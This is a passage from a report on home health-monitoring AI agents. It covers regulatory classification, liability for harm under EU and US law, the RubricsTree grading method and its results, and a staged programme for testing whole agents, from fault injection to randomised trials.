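One conversation can move the app from the first row of the table to the third, for example if a user sees a high heart rate and asks "Is it an infection?" and the orchestrator answers "Probably". FDA's wellness conditions cover what a product does as well as what its label claims, so a company that wants to stay in the first row has to stop the orchestrator from answering such questions. Users of ChatGPT Health can ask the same question, regardless of the product's intended use.

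### Who answers for harm

Suppose the app tells a man that his melanoma looks harmless, and a doctor diagnoses it a year later. Four things contributed to the error: the supplier had released an update that lowered the classifier's scores, the app's developer had kept the old threshold, the phone's camera software had smoothed the skin in the photo, and the man had ignored a request to take a better picture.

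A claim would most likely target the app's developer first, because it chose the modules, set the threshold and sold the advice. The supplier may share responsibility if the update was defective or came without notice, but its position is much stronger if it warned customers that scores would fall. The phone's maker could argue that it sold a camera and not a medical device, and the man's own conduct might reduce his compensation.

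A new EU directive on product liability clarifies parts of this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims against makers of defective components as well as the maker of the whole product. A maker remains responsible for defects from updates under its control. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The record described earlier, of which versions and readings produced the advice, could help either side.

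US law is less settled, because product liability is mostly state law and courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. Full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks many claims under state law, but the clearance that most moderate-risk devices receive usually does not. Makers of prescription devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, but this defence is hard to apply when no doctor is involved. Courts have rarely had to decide what duty a supplier of a general language model owes to someone who relied on another company's medical app.

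In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic call for clear accountability and for tests that cover the whole task, including when an agent escalates. They assume that a clinician approves high-impact decisions. If a home agent's terms of use transfer that role to the user, the person approving those decisions is the one least able to spot a mistake.

### What RubricsTree measures

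Testing a whole agent requires a way to grade thousands of free-text answers. RubricsTree, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed at Google Research, replaces a general question such as "Is this answer harmful?" with more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. Health experts developed them by reviewing 4,000 real questions to a personal health agent. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria and another checks the answer against them. The score is

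S = Σ(w_i × f_i) / Σw_i

where f_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. The weight w_i comes from dividing the total equally at each branch of the tree. If a part of the score has four branches with five criteria each, every criterion counts for 5%. An answer that fails to send someone to hospital but does everything else right would then score 95%, so developers should treat the most important safety criteria as separate pass-or-fail tests.

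RubricsTree agreed well with a separate panel of six experts, at 0.876 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier Google evaluator that gives more general ratings reached 0.291. Zhang and colleagues then degraded the agent's instructions or data and counted how often the score fell. The table gives the range across four kinds of question.

| What they changed | Score fell with RubricsTree | Score fell with the earlier evaluator |
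|---|---|---|
| Replaced health data with plausible false values | 97–100% | 49–58% |
| Added unsafe instructions | 94–97% | 56–71% |
| Removed necessary health data | 67–89% | 23–36% |
| Removed care instructions | 63–76% | 40–69% |

The earlier evaluator performed close to chance on false values, since random variation alone would lower the score about half the time. It usually gave higher scores when data were missing, perhaps because a vague answer contains fewer statements that can be marked wrong. RubricsTree is much better, but it performs worst on gaps and missing context, which are common in home monitoring.

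These results describe the evaluator, not the safety of the agent. The scores fell by about two-thirds when the data were false, so the agent's answers evidently got much worse. The method also needs a clean version of each case for comparison, which a live system with a faulty sensor does not have. Only one of the six experts was an experienced physician, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the selection step may leave out rare but critical criteria. The judges were all Gemini models. The FDA is considering requiring graders, including language models, to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Under that requirement, Google could not rely on Gemini judges alone for its own product.

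HealthBench-Hard is a set of difficult health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Using these criteria as instructions or feedback raised the scores of Gemini and GPT-5.4 models by 19% to 66%. This is useful for improving answers, but an agent trained on one set of criteria needs a different set for its safety test.

### Testing the whole system

A full test programme would start with faults that cannot hurt anyone and end with real patients. No published health-monitoring agent described in this report has passed every stage. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that research is still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings.

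Testers run each case twice, once normally and once with a single deliberate fault, such as a blurred photo, another person's heart rate, a missing week or a false diagnosis in the profile. They do this for every module and for pairs of modules that share a sensor. They should measure how often the advice becomes less safe, whether the agent warns the user, and whether the false value remains in the profile. Earlier experiments found that agents often act on such faulty data, but those experiments tested simulated tools or separate parts, not a complete home-monitoring agent.

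Testers can simulate slow deterioration by adding a gradual rise in heart rate, for example 0.1 beats per minute a day, to real recordings from healthy people. To check for false alarms, they can give other simulated patients a new watch or a change of season instead. To pass, the agent might have to advise 90% of the deteriorating patients to see a doctor within 60 days, with no more than one false alarm per healthy person a year. HiMe's test with artificial anomalies comes closest to this, but it did not follow illnesses over months. Most designs could not attempt this test. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* reviewed 49 agent studies and found that about 92% had no way for an event to start the agent and about 98% had no drift detection.

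**Repeated runs.** An agent that gives safe advice 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving safe advice in all ten of ten independent runs of the same case (0.9^10). A result of 100 runs without a dangerous answer is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. The runs must also cover many different cases, because repeating one textbook stroke case 3,000 times doesn't test how the agent handles asthma. ChatGPT Health, which changed its advice on the same case of ketoacidosis, would fail a strict version of this test.

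**Silent operation.** The agent then receives live data from people in ordinary care, and the researchers record its advice without showing it to patients or their doctors. FDA's discussion paper calls this "shadow deployment". It exposes the agent to missing data, bad photos and software updates without letting its advice harm anyone. Researchers must also follow up people the agent did not flag, and decide in advance when they will intervene to warn someone in danger. This stage is slow when the illness is rare. If one user in 1,000 has a serious event each year, following 10,000 people for a year yields about ten events. An agent that catches eight of them could have a true sensitivity from 44% to 97%. The published accounts of the six systems compared at the start describe no such test.

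The last stage is a prospective trial that randomly assigns people to the agent or to whatever they would otherwise use, because silent operation cannot show what people do with the advice. The trial should measure late diagnoses, emergency admissions, unnecessary visits and anxiety, as well as whether users like the agent. Suppose 2% of people in the comparison group have a dangerously late diagnosis within a year. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5% would need about 10,800 people in each group. HiMe's field study had nine people and no comparison group, and the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues used hypothetical symptoms.

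The company may replace the version being tested before such a trial ends. It could freeze every component until then, but that would leave known faults unfixed. A more workable rule would allow small changes if the system passes the first three tests again, and require a new period of silent operation whenever the orchestrator, a classifier or the escalation threshold changes substantially.
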